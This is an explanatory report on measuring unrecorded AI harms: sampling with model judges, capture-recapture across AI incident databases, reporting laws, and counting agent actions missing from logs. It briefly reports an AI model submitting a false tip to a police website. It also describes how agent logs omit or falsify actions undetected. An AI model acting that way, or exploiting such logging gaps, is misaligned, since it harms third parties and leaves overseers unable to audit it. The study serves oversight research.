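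Pinterest draws a new random sample of posts each day, and a large language model labels them. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and the prevalence estimate corrects for those unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

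In a simulation with made-up data, using the risk score roughly quadrupled the share of violating posts in the sample and made the 95% range 46% narrower. Relying on the score much more heavily made the range almost three times as wide, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate, the range widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

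The prevalence of violating content on Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute for the daily sample. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't work out what share of violating content its users and filters catch.

### Gaps between languages

A single random sample can also show whether filters work worse in some languages than in others. Pinterest stores enough detail about each sampled post to calculate prevalence by the viewer's country, the part of the site and the age of the post. An AI developer could do the same by language.

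Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 conversations are in English and 10,000 are in Swahili, and that 390 of the 400 harmful conversations the classifier caught are in English. The random check covers about 1,800 English and 200 Swahili conversations, and it finds four harmful ones in English and two in Swahili:

| | Caught | Found in the random check | Estimated missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
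| English | 390 | 4 of 1,800 | 199 | 66% |
| Swahili | 10 | 2 of 200 | 100 | 9% |

The overall catch rate is 57%, but it differs greatly between English and Swahili. In the flagged data, harm appears four times as common per conversation in English as in Swahili, yet the estimated rate of harm is lower in English, at 0.65% compared with 1.1%.

But the Swahili figure depends on two conversations. Its 95% range is 12 to 356 missed conversations, which means a catch rate between 3% and 45%. To measure how well the classifier works in Swahili, a developer should sample Swahili conversations at a much higher rate than other conversations and use reviewers who read Swahili well. Reviewers who rely on poor translations may miss the same conversations as the classifier.

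### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People can't read a million posts a day, so companies increasingly use a language model to label them. A *judge* is a model or person that labels outputs as harmful or harmless, sometimes wrongly. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs it labels harmless.

Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly labels 9% of all outputs harmful and wrongly labels another 4.5% harmful, so the observed rate is 13.5%. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, originally for medical screening tests:

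true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%

Analysts have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates. In each evaluation, the judge labelled 1,000 outputs and the calibration set had 200. Without the correction, the 95% range almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. With the correction, the range contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

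The correction is much less accurate for rare harms. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads all 99,500 unflagged conversations, of which 300 are harmful. It labels about 270 of the 300 as harmful, but also mislabels about 990 harmless conversations as harmful. The correction recovers the 300 if the analyst knows the specificity exactly. If the analyst assumes 99% but the true figure is 99.2%, the estimate falls to about 75, and if the true figure is 98.8%, it rises to about 520.

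To estimate the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,500 harmless conversations. If they instead labelled 9,500 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and ignored the judge, they would get a range of roughly 200 to 400, which is a better estimate for less work.

When harms are rare, a small mistake about the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) biases the estimated harm rate far more than an equal mistake about sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of assuming the wrong error rates, and its formula implies that the first bias is about 330 times as large as the second at a harm rate of 0.3%.

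Pinterest tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. They normally publish uncorrected figures internally and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Below that threshold, false positives can make up as much as a tenth of the measured prevalence, which is tolerable for tracking trends but less so for estimating a total.

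### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines labels from people and a model judge without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate on a large set of outputs, then subtracts the judge's average error on a small random sample that people have also labelled.

Suppose the judge labels 13.5% of 100,000 outputs harmful. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 98 harmful (9.8%), while the judge labels 132 of the same 1,000 harmful (13.2%). The judge's rate on the sample was 3.4 percentage points too high, so the estimate for the full set is 13.5 − 3.4 = 10.1%.

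A refinement called PPI++ lets the analyst choose how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best value is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 9.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 10.0%. The best λ is higher when the judge's labels track the human ones more closely. It is zero for a useless judge, so with enough data to choose λ well, the method does no worse than human labels alone.

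*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction if people label a random sample of the outputs under study. It also shows that, under general assumptions, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because calibration sets are often not random samples. For example, a team might collect equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples to study a judge's mistakes, then use the judge on data where 1% is harmful.

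In that case, the judge's average error on the calibration set would be wrong for the new data, so prediction-powered inference would be biased. Rogan-Gladen would still work if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. This advantage largely disappears for a developer who can draw a fresh random sample from its own records, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

### When a judge beats human labels alone

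Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how many human labels a judge can replace. If the judge's labels have a correlation of ρ with the human labels, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, however many outputs the judge reads. Applied to the examples above, the formula gives:

| Harm rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Value of each human label |
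|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 2.3 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 99.9% | 2.9 |

In the second row, 2,000 human labels combined with a judge are only about as informative as 2,500 human labels alone. The judge agrees with people 99% of the time, but that doesn't show it can detect harm, because a useless judge that called everything harmless would agree with them 99.7% of the time.

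By their main theorem, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of the human labels. For safety, a model's "accuracy" is the share of its outputs that are harmless, so the limit applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful outputs. With 300 harmful conversations, the limit applies to the judge in the second row, which makes about 1,000 mistakes, but not to the one in the third row, which makes about 130. Judges for rare harms therefore need extremely high specificity to save much human work.

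Dorner and colleagues also tested real judges on a multiple-choice test and a set of chatbot conversations. The gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Newer judges may do better than the models they used, which are now old, but the theorem holds for any judge that makes too many mistakes relative to the harms it is meant to detect.

Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction works better than using the same number of human labels on a plain random sample. If a judge is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless outputs, it must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to do better, even in the best case, when half of the outputs are harmful. Their formula implies that a judge with 95% accuracy helps only if the harm rate is above about 6%, and one with 99% accuracy only if it is above about 1%.

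None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, apparently because the task was easier. The failures are partly due to the correction method, since PPI++ can still get some benefit from a judge too inaccurate for Rogan-Gladen.

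Shen and colleagues improved on PPI++ by ruling out implausible error rates. They used the human labels to set a likely range for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then found the harm rate within those limits that best fit all the labels. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less variable. On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot answers, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9%. Stratifying the outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 23% for the toxic comments and more than 30% for the unsafe answers. A 30% reduction is about what 40% more human labels would achieve. The benefit was greatest when people had labelled only a few outputs.

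All these methods can fail if analysts reuse a calibration set where it doesn't apply. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful in both English and Swahili, and a judge has 98% specificity in both languages, but its sensitivity is 90% in English and 60% in Swahili. If an analyst uses the English figures for both, the corrected rate is 5% for English but 3.3% for Swahili, so the Swahili outputs wrongly appear safer.

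Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the number the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by. For one judge, this was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the calibration. One comparison that reused a calibration set pointed to the wrong model with high confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

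Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before using the same calibration set for several models. This takes additional human labels, so reusing old ones saves less labeling than it seems to. The same check makes sense before sharing a calibration set across languages or types of harm.

### Harms outside the text or outside the records

A random check can only find harms that reviewers can recognise from the conversation. A polite letter about an unpaid invoice may be part of a fraud, and a confident answer about a drug dose may have put someone in hospital after the conversation ended. Someone planning an attack could split the questions between several accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. Reviewers would label all of these harmless, and reading more conversations would not change that. Neither the Rogan-Gladen estimator nor prediction-powered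 inference can correct this error, because both rely on the human labels being correct.

For some of these harms, a developer could ask a random sample of users what happened next, much as victim surveys do. Some users would refuse or never learn that the AI's answer had caused a problem, but the survey could still find harms that the text doesn't show.

The sample also covers only what the developer has kept and is allowed to read. It leaves out deleted conversations, conversations with customers whose contracts forbid storage, and conversations with models that people run on their own computers. If the 100,000 conversations in the first example were only half of the total, the estimate of 700 harmful ones would apply only to that half. Doubling it to cover both halves would assume that people behave the same way when nobody keeps a record.

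## Whether AI incident databases can be used to estimate unreported incidents

A random sample covers only the records that one company holds. AI harms happen at thousands of companies, public agencies and homes, and nobody can draw a sample from all of them. Public incident databases are the nearest thing to a common list, but the three best known are all incomplete. Capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them, might be used to estimate the unreported incidents. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an estimate. An estimate based on these databases alone would be hard to interpret, because most of their incidents come from the news and each database has different criteria for what to count.

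### How the databases gather incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 supporting documents in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database had reached incident number 1828. The number of incidents may be slightly lower, since editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

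According to the AI Incident Database's leaderboard, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had contributed 902 new incidents by July 2026, more than half of the total. What he decides to look into therefore has a large effect on the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them are from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo had prompted him to work backwards through the local press, which sharply raised the chance that a deepfake there would be recorded. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms happened.

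The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a largely automatic system called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. At the start of December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,100 when the OECD page showed entries from early October.

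The third database is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became public, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It also accepts submissions from the public, which editors review. In 2025, Richards and colleagues reported that it held hundreds of incidents and that both it and the AI Incident Database draw mainly on news and trade media.

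Some other trackers reuse reports from existing databases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Comparing the two would show almost complete overlap and so give an estimate of almost no missing incidents, however many are actually missing.

The AI Incident Database may be becoming less dependent on journalists. Its current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), make court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures the preferred main source for a new incident. Of the five newest reports on its front page in mid-November, four were notices from the organisations concerned, including one from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. Five reports are too few to establish a trend, and editors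 can only add notices that someone has chosen to publish.

### What the overlap would measure

Suppose 10,000 AI incidents happen in a year and 1,000 of them are reported in the news. Two databases each independently record 60% of those 1,000 and none of the other 9,000. Each database has 600 incidents and they share 360, so the two-list estimate is 600 × 600 / 360 = 1,000. This is the correct number of incidents reported in the news, but only a tenth of the true total.

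Adding a third database that relies on the news would not reveal the problem. Each pair would again give an estimate of 1,000, and a model that treats all three as independent would fit the counts perfectly. The missing 9,000 would include most job applicants whom screening software wrongly rejected, since they have no story to give a journalist.

An estimate based on the overlap between databases would probably be too low, even for incidents in the news. A story that runs in a hundred newspapers is more likely to reach every database than a paragraph in one local paper, so the databases overlap most on the famous cases, which makes them look more complete than they are.

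The OECD acknowledges that its incident database probably covers only some AI incidents and hazards, but it doesn't estimate what share. Its report *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines how media attention shifts between 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. This is a reasonable use of the data because the analysis is meant to measure news coverage.

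Differences in definition push the estimate up, so it would not be a safe minimum either. Of the 17 newest entries on the OECD's monitor at the start of December, six were hazards. They included a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios, so entries like these have almost no chance of a match in the AI Incident Database.

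Suppose an analyst compares 1,800 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 19,500 entries from the monitor and finds 1,000 matches, a number invented for this example. The estimated total is 35,100 incidents. If a third of the monitor's entries are hazards and the analyst removes them first, the estimate falls to 23,400. Including hazards would inflate a real estimate too, but nobody knows whether this upward error would be larger than the downward error from relying on the news.

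### One event or a thousand outputs

The three databases also divide events differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss what they call multiplicity, where one AI system fails many people in nearly the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people. Thirty complain to the company and two sue. Newspapers cover the story in June and again in September, when the lawsuits begin. The records might then look like this:

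| Record | Likely entries |
|---|---|
| Company's conversation logs | 1,000 |
| Company's complaints file | 30 |
| Court filings | 2 |
| AI Incident Database | 1 incident with many reports attached |
| OECD's monitor | 2, one for each wave of coverage |

The last two rows differ because the databases handle later reports differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the existing incident. The OECD adds articles to an entry for only four days and warns that later ones will probably become a separate event. Years of litigation against a company could therefore count as one incident in the first database and a dozen in the second.

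Record linkage would be difficult because entries can overlap or combine separate events. In early October, the OECD's monitor had three overlapping entries about AI-assisted attacks on South Korean financial firms, and two of them mentioned the same 146 loan agents. On 1 December, one of its entries combined cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Another entry covered a breach of Canadian government networks alone. An analyst could count one match or several, depending on how the other database had divided the same events.

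Besides incidents, the AI Incident Database has two categories that affect the count, "issues" and "variants". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced both in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. An issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They added this category because their review queue was filling up with reports of risks that had not led to a specific event. A variant is a new incident that involves the same AI system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. They added variants to help them cope with generative AI, which they expected to produce incidents much faster than before.

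Atherton and McGregor let editors record an event as a full incident rather than a variant if treating it as a variant would hide distinct people or places. An influence campaign can have one record for the whole operation and another for a single fake video within it. These rules make the archive easier to search, but they also mean that its incidents aren't a consistent unit for counting. Atherton lists Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users as one incident, but lists two delivery robots hitting Chicago bus shelters two days apart as two.

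An analyst could avoid some of this by counting faulty systems instead of separate harms, but that would bring back event-size bias. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of reaching a given list. A system that fails 1,000 times is almost certain to be on the list, while one that fails ten times has a chance of about 10%. The lists would include the same systems that fail most often, so they would appear nearly complete when they are not. Counting each person harmed instead would require records of individual victims, which news-based databases rarely have.

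### A false police tip and late discovery

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described this and other cases that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), respectively.

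Late discovery like this breaks the closed-population assumption. The false tip happened in July, but at the end of August no incident list could have included it because nobody had recognised it as an AI incident. By October several lists could have included it, so the set of July incidents available to be listed had grown since August.

Suppose 100 incidents happen in July, and people have discovered 50 of them by the end of August. Two lists compiled at that point contain 25 and 20 of the discovered incidents, with 10 incidents on both lists. The estimate is 25 × 20 / 10 = 50, which is half the true total.

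Now suppose the compiler of the first list waits until October, when reviewers have searched all the relevant logs, and records 50 of the 100 incidents. The first list still shares 10 entries with the August list of 20, so the estimate is 50 × 20 / 10 = 100. One late list is enough to correct the total if incidents discovered early are no more likely to be on it than those discovered late.

The delay can be much longer than two months. One of the incidents added between May and July 2026 was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. The databases can also assign different dates to the same incident. Atherton and McGregor use the date of the event where they can, then the date when harm first occurred, and a publication date as a last resort. The OECD's monitor dates a leak of South Korean parole records to 1 December 2026, even though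 the records had been online for over a year. Before comparing lists, an analyst would have to re-date the entries by when the harm happened and leave out recent months.

### Sources that find incidents by other routes

A more defensible study would combine sources that capture incidents in different ways. A regulator learns of a crash because a company has to report it, an insurer because somebody claims compensation, and a court because somebody sues. A company's logs may contain events that nobody outside has noticed. Wei and Heim point to American agriculture, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies contribute information about harm from pesticides. They also cite a study of an emergency room in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

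Different reporting routes can still be connected. A lawsuit often leads to news coverage, and an insurer may ask for a police report before paying. Both connections would increase the overlap between lists and make the estimate too low. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would improve the monitor's coverage but make it less independent of a separate list of court cases.

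Company logs would probably add the most, but they are hard to obtain. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written record of harms can become evidence against the company in court. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. If a company shared only the cases that were already public, its list would overlap almost perfectly with the news, and the estimated number of unreported incidents would be close to zero.

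The sources would also need common definitions. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people who know of an incident, and reports from the public and journalists. All would contain a standard set of information, which could produce three lists with comparable entries if each report were labelled with its source.

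McGregor and colleagues have also proposed an identifier that several databases could use for the same incident, which would make matching much easier. They want databases to share their entries too, which helps people learn from accidents. But once two databases copy from each other, researchers can't use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed unless each database records which incidents it found itself.

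Finally, the analyst would need to stratify incidents by type of harm, severity, country and language. Voice-cloning fraud may reach both banks and the police, while hiring discrimination may reach only an employment tribunal. If a stratum has only one source, the analyst has no overlap between sources from which to estimate unreported incidents, and a single worldwide total would hide that gap.

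### Self-driving crashes

Self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions. A 2021 order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, revised in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driver-assistance features, which need human supervision, but sets a higher threshold for reporting their crashes. Police collision records and insurance claims could provide two more lists, and all three would usually include a time, a place and a vehicle. Crash rates can also be calculated per mile driven.

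The analyst would have to restrict the lists to the same kind of event. Suppose companies report 100 crashes in a city and the police record 40, of which 27 match. The estimated total is 100 × 40 / 27, or about 148 crashes. But if 10 of the 40 crashes recorded by the police were too minor for companies to have to report, and none of those 10 matched, only 30 belong in the comparison, and the estimate falls to 100 × 30 / 27, or about 111. The analyst would also have to remove duplicates, since a carmaker and the company operating the car may both report the same crash.

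News-based databases would be a poor third list here, because many of their robotaxi incidents are not collisions. Atherton lists a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin and another that entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Even a very accurate study of crash reports might not show how often such incidents happen.

Crashes involving driver-assistance features should have their own stratum, separate from robotaxi crashes. A company that runs its own robotaxis can check each car's logs, but a carmaker may not hear of a customer's crash unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. The police may not know whether the feature was on. For one fatal crash into a Texas home, the only evidence in the AI Incident Database that the feature was on is the Tesla driver's reported statement.

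### Which reports the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents could eventually supply better lists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

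A second duty requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. It was due to begin in August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The reporting duty depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so in practice it is delayed too, until December 2027 for hiring software. An official EU-wide list of wrongful rejections by such software is therefore at least a year away, and it would include only cases that providers recognise as serious incidents.

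The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms and start with voluntary reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

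As McGregor notes, the EU and Californian laws cover only the most serious cases. A false police tip marked as spam would probably not qualify under either. Mandatory reports may therefore help estimate how many severe incidents go unrecorded, but they will reveal little about minor ones, which are probably far more common.

Outside researchers may not be able to use California's incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries due from 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. Capture-recapture requires matching individual incidents across sources, so state officials would have to do the matching themselves or let someone they trust do it.

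## Counting AI agent actions missing from every log

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to edit a file, update a customer's account or send an email. Its logs matter for judging safety because a pass-or-fail score may conceal dangerous actions that the agent took along the way, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. But logs miss events too. Agent actions are easier to check than incidents scattered around the world, because an experimenter can secretly record every action and compare an estimate with the true count. Theodoro (2026) did this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, and the estimates were accurate in a live test but failed badly in several simulations.

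### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Many systems protect logs with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry later breaks the chain. Suppose an agent takes five actions and the software never records the third. The entry for the fourth action then contains the code for the second, so the chain is unbroken even though an action is missing.

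In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log of this kind that they built for AI agents. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history that they introduced. But they list completeness as an "explicit non-goal", because the recorder can only protect events that reach it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain, which is used to detect later changes to a log, verified in all 28. Gaps also appeared without interference. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, refused tool calls that the model had made and recorded neither the calls nor the refusals.

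Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no analysis of a log alone can confirm that it includes every action. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent may have sent only the two approved emails in the log, or it may also have sent a third without approval that the log omitted. The log, including its signatures, is identical in both cases, so any rule that confirms the claim from the log alone would also confirm it when it is false. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would show whether every action was logged.

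The obvious remedy is to keep a second record that the agent's own software does not write. Dai and colleagues compared such a record with the agent's own and detected 64 of 66 altered records, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. This comparison is better than an estimate because it shows which entries are missing. But it only works if the second record is complete, and ordinary logging systems lose data even when nobody interferes. OpenTelemetry is a common open-source system for collecting such records. According to its guide *Resiliency*, its collector by default drops data it has failed to deliver for five minutes. The collector also drops new data when its queue is full, and loses whatever it holds in memory if it crashes.

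*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in an agent's record, which is the average catch probability. The paper also notes that retries, fallbacks and handoffs between agents are often missing or poorly recorded, so the undercount is unlikely to be random. Calculating the share requires the true number of relevant actions, which is unknown if every log has gaps.

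### A live test with a known total

For the main test, Theodoro recorded sessions in which two language models worked through queues of tickets. Two programs then replayed those sessions, making the same tool calls at the same moments. Each run took about two minutes and included 316 to 353 actions, counting only tool calls that changed something or sent data out. A ledger that the estimator could not access recorded every action.

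The estimator used three incomplete lists of actions. Two came from telemetry (automatic reports on what software is doing), one from the programs making the calls and the other from the systems receiving them. The third came from the end state, meaning the final contents of the environment and any outgoing messages, with each item traced to the action that last changed it. The end state did not show an action if a later one overwrote or undid it. Theodoro chose tickets that often corrected or reversed earlier work, so about two fifths of the actions were missing from the third list.

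Each kind of telemetry passed through its own relay on the way to storage. Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The relays and the programs, running on their default settings, lost records without anyone deleting them. On average, one telemetry log missed 19% of actions and the other missed 30%, and 6.8% of actions were missing from all three lists.

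### Why the estimator pairs telemetry with the end state

The two telemetry logs lose records in the same outages, so they overlap far more than independent lists would. Theodoro therefore merged them into one list of actions that appear in any telemetry and compared it with the end state. The estimate is then the Lincoln-Petersen estimate for two lists:

hidden actions = (end state only × telemetry only) / both

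These are the average counts per run:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In telemetry | 167 | 109 |
| Not in telemetry | 33 | unknown |

The estimated number of hidden actions is 33 × 109 / 167, or about 22. The ledger shows that the true average was about 23.

Merging the telemetry logs makes their dependence on each other irrelevant. Epidemiologists also merge dependent sources. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* describes a count of breast cancer cases in which two of the three sources shared fewer cases than expected by chance. Those two sources alone gave an estimate of 958 cases. Merging them and comparing the result with the third source gave an estimate of 803.

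The merged telemetry and the end state still have to be independent, meaning that actions both telemetry logs lost must be as likely to show up in the end state as all other actions. This was nearly true on average over the whole test, where 59.6% of the lost actions and 60.4% of the rest showed up in the end state. If the end state had shown only 28 of the 56 actions that telemetry lost in an average run, the estimated number of actions missing from all three records would have fallen to 18, while the true number would have risen to 28.

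### How often the range contained the true count

Before the main runs, Theodoro set a target for how often the 95% range should contain the true count. The results had to show, after allowing for chance, that it does so at least 90% of the time. The range contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97% (margin of error 94.4% to 98.5%). This met the target, although Theodoro had predicted it would not.

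Theodoro had excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical faults such as late tool calls. Counting those as failures gives a success rate of 269 out of 300, or 89.7%, with a margin of error from 85.7% to 92.6%, so the runs don't show that the 90% target was met.

The exclusions were probably harmless. The power log shows that the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery around most of the excluded runs. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left complete data, and the range contained the true count in 19 of them. Including those 20 runs would bring the total to 288 of 300. Theodoro calculated this total after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the two figures planned in advance.

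The runs were also not fully independent. Each replayed 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so any two runs from the same pool shared eight sessions on average. Allowing for this overlap lowers the bottom of the margin of error from 94.4% to about 91.5%, but the adjustment is too imprecise to rule out a figure below 90%.

The estimates were close to the true counts. The median error was 3.9 actions, out of more than 300, and the median range was 32 actions wide. Of the eight ranges that missed the true count, seven ended one to five actions below it, and one started nine actions above it.

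Much of this accuracy comes from the choice of lists. Chapman's simple formula had almost the same median error on the same two lists, but its narrower range contained the true count in only 250 of the 277 runs. Theodoro's range is wider because it allows for differences between sessions in what the logs caught, and an outage tends to increase those differences.

Without the end state, the method almost always failed. Theodoro applied Chapman's formula to the two telemetry logs alone, and the range contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. On average, about 56 actions were missing from both logs, but the formula estimated fewer than two. Both logs had recorded nearly everything outside the outage and very little during it, so their large overlap made them look almost complete. The method might do better with two logs whose relays failed at different times, but this experiment did not test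 that.

### Failures without warning

Before the live test, Theodoro ran four studies in which a program deleted some of the records from agents' complete logs. These studies show how the method can go wrong, but their results are not directly comparable with those of the live test because they used three lists and chose a log-linear model by its BIC score.

The first problem was inexact matching. Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by a unique identifier, which sometimes paired two different actions that had the same effect. On back-office tasks, the 95% range contained the true count 89.3% of the time, compared with 94.8% for exact matching. On tasks involving computer infrastructure, it did so 40.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for exact matching. The first back-office simulation had given 94.0%, close to the intended 95%, and the lower figure emerged when Theodoro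 repeated it with 30 new sets of random deletions. Even unique identifiers help only if the entries are sound, and when 5% of the entries had duplicates in all three logs, the range contained the true count 9.4% of the time.

In another study, agents could use a tool that carried out many actions in a single call. The two telemetry-style logs recorded the call but did not list the actions within it. Agents used the tool for 86% of their actions, and the share of ranges containing the true count fell to 75.9%. Even when the logs listed each action, the share fell to 46.9% if all the entries for a call were lost together, compared with 95.2% if the same entries were lost one at a time.

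Another failure occurred when the loss rate depended on the type of action. The method assumes that lost actions are as visible as the rest, and a moderate violation of this assumption was more misleading than a severe one. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that the end state could not show, the range contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Raising the loss rate by four fifths brought the figure back to 90.7%, but only because the average range had grown from 39 actions to about 1,900.

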